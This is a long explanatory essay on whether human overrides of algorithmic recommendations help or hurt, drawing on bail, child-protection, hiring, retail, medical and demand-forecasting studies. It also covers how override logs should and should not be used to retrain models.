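The method can't show how the algorithm would do at a release rate higher than the most lenient judge's, and it rests on that judge's caseload, which may be small. The lenient judge also chose the first 100 people to detain, so if those were good choices, the algorithm gets credit for them.

Kleinberg and others used this approach in a 2018 study of bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites that study as evidence that an algorithm can substantially outperform a judge working alone. The 2023 paper examines what happens when judges see the algorithm's recommendation and overrule it, which is closer to the question a decision log raises.

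### Sixty-two bail judges

The study covers a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, one of the first places in the country to give bail judges a risk assessment. It uses 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for everyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16 per cent of defendants, and release for the rest. Judges detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations.

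The city suits the question because the law gives its bail judges a single aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. They may consider only facts about a defendant that bear on the risk of misconduct. A rota covers the court day and night, so among people arrested at the same time, chance largely determines who gets which judge. The judges also usually decide from the written report, before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, so the researchers could read most of what the judges knew.

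A judge may override the algorithm simply from a wish to release more people, which is no sign of poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = M − A

M is the share of people the judge released who then committed misconduct. A is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. A positive Δ means the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made decisions worse.

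The researchers can calculate M directly from the court records, but they have to estimate A because some of the people the algorithm would have released stayed in jail. They first estimate the average risk of all defendants in the sample. To do this, they plot each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, draw a straight line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. A judge who released everyone would have a misconduct rate equal to the average risk of all defendants, so the value at the end of the line, 14.7 per cent, is their estimate of that average.

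They then do the same for only the defendants at or below a given risk score. The algorithm recommended releasing about 84.5 per cent of defendants, and for this group the line ends at 13.8 per cent. That is A for any judge who releases the same share. If 17 per cent of the people such a judge released committed misconduct, Δ would be 3.2 percentage points. They use other cut-offs to find A for the other judges.

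Some judges decided only a few hundred cases, so the researchers correct for chance. They estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Without the random assignment of cases, the same records would be consistent with any figure from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse.

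The result holds under different ways of drawing the line. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assumed the best and worst cases for everyone beyond. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The differences between judges also lasted. After an adjustment for noise, judges' performance in the first half of the cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the second half.

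The estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than a random draw is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true figure could be below half. But other results in the study support it. The people whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent, higher than the 14.7 per cent estimated for all defendants. The judges therefore seem to have detained people who were, on average, less risky than those they released.

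The judges were compared with a fairly weak algorithm. Choosing the 84.5 per cent of defendants with the lowest scores gives a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent when choosing at random. When the researchers tried a more sophisticated model, the share of judges who did worse than the model rose to 95 per cent.

The 90 per cent is the share of judges, not the share of overrides that were wrong. A judge with a positive Δ may have made many good overrides and a somewhat larger number of bad ones. A developer could not use the result to mark individual rows of a log as right or wrong, and the method is not precise enough even to grade individual judges reliably.

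A bank could apply this method to loan officers by replacing misconduct with defaults and release rates with approval rates. It would need to log which officer decided each case and assign applications in rotation. Many lenders would not meet the second condition. For instance, some would send difficult cases to senior staff, whose default rates would then look bad no matter how well they judged.

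### What the better judges do differently

Angelova and colleagues could not grade individual judges, so they compared those who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The better group did not override less often, and it did not differ significantly in experience, sex, race, politics or legal training. Police work was the only background that mattered, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

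The two groups also used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. The researchers trained a model for each group to predict its release decisions from those inputs alone. The two models had almost identical misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the original algorithm's. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, which suggests that they made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so the other things they considered seem to have made their decisions worse.

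This is the study's most direct evidence on what retraining a model to agree with reviewers would do. A model that copied the weaker judges would pick up their habits, which account for about 0.7 of the 3.5-point gap between them and the algorithm, though an estimate that small could be due to chance. It would not pick up most of their inconsistency, which is hard to predict. A model that copied the better judges would lack the private information that made them better. In this setting, the risk of inheriting mistakes is therefore real but perhaps modest, and the larger problem is that the model would gain so little from copying the judges.

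The written reports give some idea of which facts helped. Weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had an address in another state or no telephone number, though neither fact predicts misconduct especially well. They were more likely to release people for whom staff had noted an aggravating factor, which does predict misconduct. Among people with the same risk score, they set money bail 9.9 percentage points more often. Better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race.

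In the same study, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail. The better judges' rate barely changed. Usually a different judge had released the person arrested, and the arrest revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. The extra detentions fell mainly on people the algorithm rated as low-risk. In a decision log, these detentions would appear as a cluster of overrides in the same direction.

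Public pressure can also affect whether judges follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The effect soon faded, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, and the pattern suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions. If so, an acceptance may show only that the recommendation protected the judge from blame.

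This evidence weakens the argument that reviewers' errors cancel out while a model's faults push all reviewers the same way. Both better and weaker judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than to release others with similar scores. If consistent overrides reveal a model's faults, this pattern would suggest a fault in the algorithm. But the models that copied the judges' habits, including this pattern, predicted misconduct no better than the algorithm did.

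Some researchers do treat agreement among experts as evidence. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes with the experts' decision wherever experts consistently agree. The proposal explicitly covers only cases where the agreement comes from expertise. If the agreement might come from a shared habit, the technique can only be used for evaluation, and people can't tell expertise from habit using an override log alone.

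Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the best judges use, a change that defenders of overrides could accept. For the electrician's bank, that would mean adding a field for signed contracts and using repayment records to test whether it helps, instead of training a model to lend whenever officers would.

### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

The best counter-evidence also comes from bail decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chooses between cash bail and release on a signature. The judge received an algorithm's scores and recommendation in a random half of 1,891 first-arrest cases and decided the rest without them.

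Randomisation avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, and in each the same unknown number, N, would behave well if released on a signature. The records show how many of these people the judge released, say 600 without the algorithm and 620 with it. The judge therefore wrongly demanded cash bail from N − 600 people without the algorithm and N − 620 with it, a difference of 20 whatever N is.

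The recommendations changed some decisions. The judge's choice differed from the algorithm's in 30 per cent of cases without the recommendation and in about 25 per cent with it. But the recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong, and the judge did not become reliably good at choosing which ones to override.

The trial never let the algorithm decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate upper and lower limits on how well it would have done. The limits depend on cases where the judge demanded cash bail and the algorithm would not have, which made up about 9 per cent of the cases the judge decided unaided. D'Amour notes that using both halves of the trial gives tighter limits than the older method of relying on the most lenient decision-maker.

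Even within those limits, the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. Using it would have led to cash bail for substantially more people who did not need it, and its overall error rate for new violent crime was significantly higher. A large language model tried in its place also did worse than the judge. The data were interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

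This need not contradict the finding from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues compare judges and the algorithm at equal release rates, while Ben-Michael and colleagues score the algorithm's recommendations as issued. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and judges imposed it in about 25 per cent. New violent crime followed in only 5 per cent of cases. When the outcome is that rare and every mistake counts equally, a harsher rule will nearly always make more mistakes. The algorithm may have ranked people well by risk but set its cut-off for cash bail too low.

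After seeing the recommendation, the judge overrode it towards leniency 162 times and towards harshness 70 times. If the cut-off was the problem, those overrides were useful evidence, but the remedy was to move the cut-off. Retraining the model to predict the judge's decisions would have been a roundabout way to do that.

### Managers, merchants and students

Employers face selective labels too, since they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to an earlier version of the paper, the test reached 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that did not yet have it. Workers hired with the test stayed in the job about 15 per cent longer. The data covered 300,000 hires, according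 to *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, an article in the recruitment trade publication ERE.

Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who did so more often ended up with worse workers. This suggests that most overrides didn't happen because managers had noticed something the test missed. The evidence is weaker than a trial's, because managers who often overrule a test may also be worse at hiring for other reasons.

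George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a cleaner experiment by a car-parts retailer. The retailer had a tool that flagged slow-selling products for removal from its stores, but its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. To find out whether the buyers were acting on real knowledge or protecting their pride, the retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The retailer could observe the results of both approaches, which avoided the problem of selective labels.

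*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for parts that were new to the market, but lowered it for established and declining parts, which made up most of the range.

Interviews suggested that the buyers did better with new parts because they had information the tool lacked. A new part has no sales history for the tool to use, but the buyers talked regularly to the manufacturers who supply car dealers. Those manufacturers know early which parts fail, because dealers handle most replacements while a vehicle is under warranty. If the retailer had retrained its tool on every override, the tool would have learned something useful about new parts, but it would also have learned to keep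 old parts too long, which is costly. Overrides that are poor on average can still include a group worth keeping, as the buyers' results with new parts show.

Store managers can also be wrong in predictable ways. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment with a system that recommends when to reorder stock and how much. Managers repeatedly delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it had not recommended. The study attributes this to behavioural biases, but an analyst with only the override log might conclude that the system's timing was wrong.

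Angelova and colleagues cite medical studies on both sides. One found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Another found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

Laboratory experiments can show how overrides relate to the size of the error. Sele and Chugunova describe one in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers matched the two sources so that their advice was almost identical, and told the students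 that both were equally accurate on average.

When students could adjust the advice, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust advice that was badly wrong than advice that was slightly wrong, and changed it by less when they did. If loan officers behaved like this, developers who relied on a log of their overrides would focus on the model's small errors rather than its worst ones.

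However, the students were not experts, and they had no customer to talk to or contract to read. The experiment shows how people adjust a number when they have little information beyond what the model has, but not how often reviewers at work are in that position.

### Whether the recorded outcome is the right one

Every comparison so far treats one recorded outcome as the truth. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, object that a model predicts an outcome that is easy to record, while the reviewer may rightly be pursuing a broader goal. A loan officer, for example, cares about creditworthiness, but the data show only defaults, which can result from an unforeseeable natural disaster. An override may therefore be correct even when the recorded outcome makes it look like a mistake.

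Algorithms often rate young defendants as high-risk because young people are more likely to be rearrested, but some judges release them anyway because they think youth reduces blame. Similarly, a child protection screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have overridden it partly because they were asking whether the child was safe now. If managers treat such overrides as failures to trust the tool, they may press staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong outcome.

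Angelova and colleagues anticipated the objection. The law in the city they studied forbids bail judges to weigh blame. A judge who releases young people because they seem less to blame would therefore still be doing worse at the assigned task, though perhaps not because of poor prediction.

The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also considered whether judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness, and found that judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to be fairer too. In every subgroup they examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

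The check on missed court dates is especially useful because courts record who fails to appear. Arrests are a questionable measure of crime, since police make unwarranted arrests and miss many offences.

This is a good reply for bail in that city. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't carry over to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may lawfully pursue several aims at once. It works for the car-parts retailer, which wanted profit and measured it. It is less convincing for hiring, where the 15 per cent gain was in how long workers stayed. A manager who overrules the test to get a better worker, knowing that the person may leave sooner, would look worse by that measure.

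Guerdan and colleagues also point out that a decision can change the outcome it is later judged by. Suppose a social worker opens an investigation into a family that the model rates as low-risk, and the help that follows prevents abuse. The records show no abuse, so the model looks right and the social worker looks overcautious. A model trained on those records will also underestimate the danger to similar families who get no help.

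The same problem may affect the bail results. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment, and if those conditions reduced misconduct, part of the judges' success came from helping defendants rather than predicting who was dangerous. Loan officers may likewise reduce the risk of default by lending a borrower less than she asked for, as happened with the electrician.

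## The view that overrides have several causes and must be sorted before use

The car-parts buyers' overrides raised profits on new parts and lowered them on old ones, so the retailer's best policy was to follow some overrides and ignore others. Some researchers expect most decision logs to contain a similar mix of helpful and harmful overrides. They argue that people override for several reasons, that each reason needs a different fix, and that developers who don't sort the overrides first will often fix the wrong thing.

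Suppose the model at the electrician's bank recommends loans for five other tradespeople, and five officers each refuse or postpone one. The first officer has heard that the applicant's main client is bankrupt. The second has the same figures as the model but thinks the debts are too large for someone with an irregular income. The third agrees with the model but has no time to finish the identity checks that day. The fourth works at a branch that does not lend to new customers. The fifth has never handled a self-employed applicant and passes the file to a specialist. All five decisions look like the same kind of override in the log, but only the bankruptcy and the worry about debts are reasons to doubt the recommendation.

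Singh and colleagues would put each of these overrides in a different category. The table shows their five types, with the bank's cases filled in.

| Type | Cause | At the bank | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The reviewer has private information | The applicant's main client is bankrupt | Add the missing information to the inputs |
| Judgment | The reviewer has the same information and disagrees | The debts look too large for an irregular income | Retrain the model on the disagreement |
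| Workflow | The reviewer agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | No time for identity checks | Leave the override out of the training data |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The branch does not lend to new customers | Record the rule, so that the model can allow for it |
| Capability | The reviewer lacks the skill or confidence to act | The officer has never handled a self-employed applicant | Support the reviewer and keep the recommendation |

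If the bank retrained its model on all five decisions, the model would learn to refuse tradespeople. Even the override about the bankruptcy would add to this error unless the bank also added a field for such news, because the training data would otherwise show only that an officer had turned down a tradesperson with good figures.

### Working out the cause

Reviewers rarely record which type of override they are making, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring it from several clues. A small change that keeps the same class of drug suggests private information or real disagreement, while a switch to a different course of treatment suggests a local rule or a lack of skill. A clinician who overrides nearly everything in one field may be unsure of that field. If 85 per cent of highly capable colleagues accept what this clinician rejects, a lack of skill is more likely. The clinician's stated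 reasons also help, where the software collects them. Because the clues often conflict, their classifier gives each override a probability for each type.

The comments on the kidney-disease alert show how hard sorting overrides by cause would be. The alert interrupted physicians as they opened a patient's chart and recommended starting or increasing a blood-pressure drug. One physician overrode it with the comment "home BP excellent". That could be private information, if the home readings were not in the record, or a judgment that home readings are more reliable than the clinic's. Another wrote "labile BP, managed by specialists" ("labile" means unstable). That physician may have been following a local division of work or reluctant to treat a difficult case.

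A third comment, "angioedema to ACE!", reported that the recommended class of drug had caused dangerous swelling. The designers had programmed the alert to suggest a different drug for patients with a recorded allergy. Either the reaction was missing from the record, which would make this a context override, or the rule failed to find it, which would be a software fault outside the five types.

The reasons on the menu are no easier to sort. A physician who chose "will discuss with patient" may have wanted to know the patient's wishes, been short of time, or been politely avoiding an unfamiliar prescription. The menu had no option for lack of confidence, and none of the example comments in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* mentions it. People are unlikely to volunteer that they don't know how to do something, so capability overrides will often be recorded under another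 reason.

Some of these overrides may not have been disagreements. Physicians who received the alert ordered treatment in line with its advice 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.6 per cent for those who did not, and many of those who received it placed the order outside the alert. A log that recorded only the response to the alert would show a rejection even if the physician followed the advice ten minutes later. Singh and colleagues would therefore link each rejected recommendation to what the clinician did next for the same patient. Acceptances can also be misleading, since in four cases physicians seem to have signed an order by mistake, and one patient found that their medication list included a drug they had never taken.

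The alert also shows a risk in discarding workflow overrides. One physician complained of not having met the patient yet, and the researchers concluded that showing the alert when the chart opened was a major design fault. Overrides about timing are poor training data for a model that recommends drugs, but they help developers evaluate the alert. Singh and colleagues agree that a high rate of workflow overrides points to an operational problem, so a developer should exclude these overrides from the training data but still count them.

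### Giving capable reviewers more weight

Singh and colleagues also want the model to learn more from some reviewers than from others. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. In their version, the chance that a clinician prefers an alternative a′ to the recommendation r is:

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)])

R is the value of an action for a patient in state s and an organisation in context c. The context includes how the organisation is paid, because a clinic that bills for each visit gains from a referral, while one that is paid for results might avoid it. The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50 per cent when the two actions are equally good and approaches 100 per cent as the alternative becomes much better.

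The new element is κ, the clinician's capability, which runs from 0 to 1. Each clinician has a separate κ for each field of medicine, and it can change over time. κ determines β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ, where β₀ and β₁ are positive numbers that the developer has to set. Under the model, a more capable clinician has a higher β and makes choices that follow the true values closely, while a less capable clinician's choices are closer to a coin toss. Training also multiplies each response by β, so capable clinicians change the model more.

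Their main example concerns SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that cut the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26 per cent. Suppose a system correctly recommends starting one, and 35 of 50 clinicians override it and refer the patient to a cardiologist. These 35 have a capability of about 0.2 in this field and are unsure how to start the drug safely. The other 15 are highly capable and accept. A model that gives every clinician equal weight learns to favour referral, because 70 per cent chose it, and stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*, the loss of recommendations that are correct but difficult to carry out.

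The table shows the example calculated as a weighted vote. The capability of 0.9 for the 15 who accept and the values of β₀ and β₁ are invented.

| Weighting | 35 who override | 15 who accept | Share favouring the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 35 × 1 = 35 | 15 × 1 = 15 | 30% |
| β₀ = 0.2, β₁ = 1 | 35 × 0.4 = 14 | 15 × 1.1 = 16.5 | 54% |
| β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 1 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | 15 × 1.4 = 21 | 46% |

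With the weighting, the system keeps recommending the drug only if each capable clinician counts for more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much as each of the others. With the values in the last row, the system would still suppress a correct recommendation.

The developer doesn't know the clinicians' capability in advance, so the method alternates between estimating capability and estimating the value of recommendations. It first holds the values fixed and rates each clinician by how well those values predict the clinician's decisions. It then holds the ratings fixed and re-estimates the values, giving more weight to higher-rated clinicians. It repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

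The result depends heavily on the starting point. If the developer began with equal weights and no other guidance, the model would learn in the first round that referral was better, because most clinicians chose it. In the next round, it would rate those clinicians as capable, because it now predicted their choices, and rate the 15 who used the drug as incapable. Further rounds would entrench the mistake. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could settle on a shared bias, so they start with recommendations from clinical guidelines and rough estimates of capability based on credentials, experience and specialty. Afterwards they check the finished model against patient outcomes that they kept out of training, and start again if its preferred actions are associated with worse results. In the heart-failure example, the model would therefore learn to favor the drug largely because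 of the guidelines, credentials and outcomes, and could not learn this from the overrides alone.

Rating people by how well the model predicts them is also unfair to reviewers with private information. A loan officer who reads contracts that aren't in the model's data will disagree with it often and for good reasons, which would lower the officer's rating. Sorting those overrides into the context type first would help, but the classifier uses the capability ratings as one of its inputs. Singh and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the three estimates will stabilize when each depends on the others.

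A simpler check is to compare override rates across levels of experience. In an illustration from the same paper, experienced internists override the heart-failure recommendation 15 per cent of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55 per cent and early-career ones 80 per cent. A lack of skill would produce that pattern. If the drug were wrong for most of these patients, the experienced internists should override the recommendation at least as often as the beginners.

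### Failures the framework does not prevent

The framework has no published validation yet. Singh and colleagues developed it while working on a single live clinical platform, and they say tests of its predictions are under way. They also warn that it protects against suppression bias but not several other failures.

If the most capable clinicians share a bad habit, from their training or from local custom, their extra weight makes the model adopt it faster than equal weighting would. The worry is realistic, because even the better bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city shared some unhelpful habits with the weaker ones. The habit may also be a prejudice. A capable clinician who treats minority patients differently without a medical reason would teach the model to do the same, and the framework has no fairness constraint to prevent this. Singh and colleagues consider such a constraint necessary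 before anyone uses the method at scale.

Once a system stops making a recommendation, its log can no longer show whether that recommendation was right. In one example, an organisation has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override recommendations to refer, so the system makes fewer of them, and soon there are few left to override. Some patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, but the log doesn't connect their decline to the missing recommendations. The override rate is low and the model's estimates look stable, so the system appears successful by the usual measures. To detect the problem, a developer has to keep testing suppressed recommendations on held-out cases, compare the system with guidelines, and track what it has stopped recommending.

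The outcome check has gaps as well. Patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere, and a slow decline at home may never be recorded. Even a recorded outcome does not show what caused it, because clinicians may refer sicker patients to cardiologists. In the first weeks of use there are few outcomes to check, so a clinician who accepts every recommendation counts as much as one who thinks carefully.

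### When the screen showed the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County's child-protection screening tool provides field evidence that reviewers sometimes have the private information this view assumes. Workers on the county's hotline decide which calls to investigate, and from August 2016 the tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. If the predicted risk of foster care reached 18, workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave the call uninvestigated. The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families.

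*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared displayed scores with recalculated ones for calls up to December 2017, leaving out calls that the county had to investigate by law. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the screen marked as needing approval to drop, but 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. The contrast was larger when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and around 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to county services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

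Workers could catch these errors because they had heard the call and could still open the original records, which were correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. Singh and colleagues would call these context overrides, though unusual ones, because the missing information was in the county's own database. The right solution was to fix the queries. If the county had instead retrained the model on the overrides, the model might have learned to treat a zero as a sign of danger, even for families with no history.

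Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later reanalysed their data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a revised paper with the same main title, using a regression that allowed for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They point out that the fault was not random, since a family's records partly predicted whether its score would be wrong. The underestimated families may therefore have been riskier than others with the same correct score. The regression still supports the finding about low scores. Workers were more likely to investigate underestimated cases than correctly scored ones of the same assessed risk, and those investigations more often led to services or reopened an earlier case.

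The finding about wrongly marked cases is much weaker. The reanalysis had only 41 of them. Workers seem to have investigated these more often than similar unmarked cases, although the difference was not significant by the study's threshold, and the investigations were less likely to produce a result. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias when disagreeing with the tool required a supervisor's approval. Workers were good at noticing danger the tool had missed, but perhaps not at dismissing its false alarms.

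In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of social workers saw a risk score for only some families. Access to the score cut children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, though the teams did not follow it mechanically and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. They had good reasons to depart from it. The score summarised a family's history but took no account of the new allegation, which the team had just heard. State law also required an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child had no history and a low score. A log of these decisions would therefore mix context overrides with protocol overrides.

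Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical. The teams may have considered both how much danger a child was in and how much a visit would help, which the algorithm did not predict.

### Testing for private information

The child-protection researchers could identify errors because they knew the correct scores. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs only inputs, decisions and outcomes. It finds pairs of cases with identical inputs and swaps the two human decisions. If the experts used nothing beyond those inputs, the swapped decisions should be as good as the originals on average. If swapping usually makes the decisions worse, the experts must have known something the inputs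 don't contain.

They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient. A simple standard score, calculated from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, also estimates whether a patient needs admission. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within 30 days.

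In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the two patients' decisions usually made no difference, because they had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Of the other 44 swaps, 42 made the decisions worse and 2 made them better. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the two numbers should have been about equal. They may have known whether the patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous and are not part of the score.

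Yet the physicians were arguably less accurate than the score. They admitted 86 per cent of patients and were right 55 per cent of the time. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time and would have missed only slightly more of the patients who needed care. Experts can therefore have valuable private information and still make worse decisions overall, because they use other information badly.

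The test evaluates a group of decisions, so it can't identify which overrides were good or which fact was missing. It also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. That is doubtful here, because a patient has to be in hospital to receive urgent treatment there, so admission itself may have produced some of the agreement between decisions and outcomes. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and that they could see whether discharged patients came back. A bank would find the test harder to use because of selective labels, meaning that it observes repayment only on the loans it approves.

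A credit model may also have hundreds of inputs, so few pairs of applicants will have identical inputs. The bank could instead pair applicants with the same model score, but a positive result would be ambiguous, because the officers might have private information or might be making better use of facts the model already has. The bank would need to add a new field in the first case and retrain the model in the second.

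In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) turn the idea into a method for combining people and models that uses human judgment only to separate cases that look the same to the algorithm. They prove that this improves on any feasible algorithm. They also find that even where algorithms do better on average, human judgment can help on particular cases, which the method can identify in advance.

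Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that private information is worth something only if it changes what the organisation should do. Suppose the electrician's bank earns €1,000 when a loan is repaid and loses €9,000 in a default, which would justify its 10 per cent cut-off. If the signed contract lowers her chance of default from 14 per cent to 12, lending would still lose €200 on average (0.88 × 1,000 − 0.12 × 9,000), so the bank should decline despite the new information. If the contract lowers it to 8 per cent, lending would gain €200 on average, which the bank would forgo by following the model's recommendation to decline. Shah and colleagues call this loss *boundary regret*, and prove that its average over everything the reviewer might report equals the value of consulting the reviewer.

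They tested the difference on 500 chest X-rays, which five radiologists had each checked for five conditions. On average across the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, the radiologists' answers substantially improved a model's predictions. When missed disease and false alarms were weighted equally, answers that improved the prediction more also tended to be worth more for the decision, in all 25 combinations. When false alarms were given five times the weight of missed disease, the radiologists' answers changed the best action in only 7 of the 25. Even among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist's answer had no estimated value for the decision in 97 per cent. A bank that finds private information in its overrides should therefore check how often that information moves an applicant across the cut-off before paying to collect it for everyone.

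### Size and direction

Some logs make overrides easier to sort because they record how far and in which direction people moved the system's figure. Companies that supply shops and hospitals often have software forecast demand for each product and let staff adjust the result. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what customers later bought. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve accuracy than raising it.

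For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) interviewed the forecasters and sat in on their meetings. On average the companies adjusted 75 per cent of their forecasts. Many changes were tiny, as if the forecasters wanted to show that they were doing their job. Forecasters probably make a large change only when they have a good reason, because managers will notice if it goes wrong. Raised forecasts suffered from optimism about promotions and price cuts, and in the three companies more than a third of them should have been lowered instead. Adjustments there reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Allowing only downward changes would have reduced it by more than 20 points.

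*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) found mostly the same pattern in about 147,000 forecasts combined from six studies. Adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only slightly more than half of the products. Raising forecasts was again more likely to do harm, and large reductions were again the most useful. But there was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. The size and direction of an override can therefore show whether it deserves attention, but they don't show that the person who made it had information the software lacked.

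A bank could try sorting overrides the same way, giving more attention to an officer who cuts a loan from €20,000 to €12,000 than to one who cuts it to €19,500. But it should not assume that reductions are better overrides than increases. They are better in demand forecasting because sales staff tend to be optimistic, whereas loan officers may be pessimistic or have no bias either way.

At the fourth company, a national retailer, overrides looked very inaccurate for a reason outside all five types. Its forecasters' upward changes seemed to double the average error, from 32 to 65 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting likely sales. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 while agreeing that 500 was the most likely figure. Retraining the software on those changes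 would have taught it to overestimate sales. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first, then adjusting separately for the cost of running out. The retailer's forecasters had done both in one step, along with their corrections for promotions, and recorded only the final number.

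## The view that too few overrides are the warning sign

The demand forecasters changed three-quarters of their software's figures. By contrast, an external audit found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, and data-protection authorities are more worried by how rarely the police override their system than by how often the forecasters do. Organisations usually add a reviewer to catch the system's mistakes. If the reviewer accepts nearly everything, the system may in effect be making the decisions.

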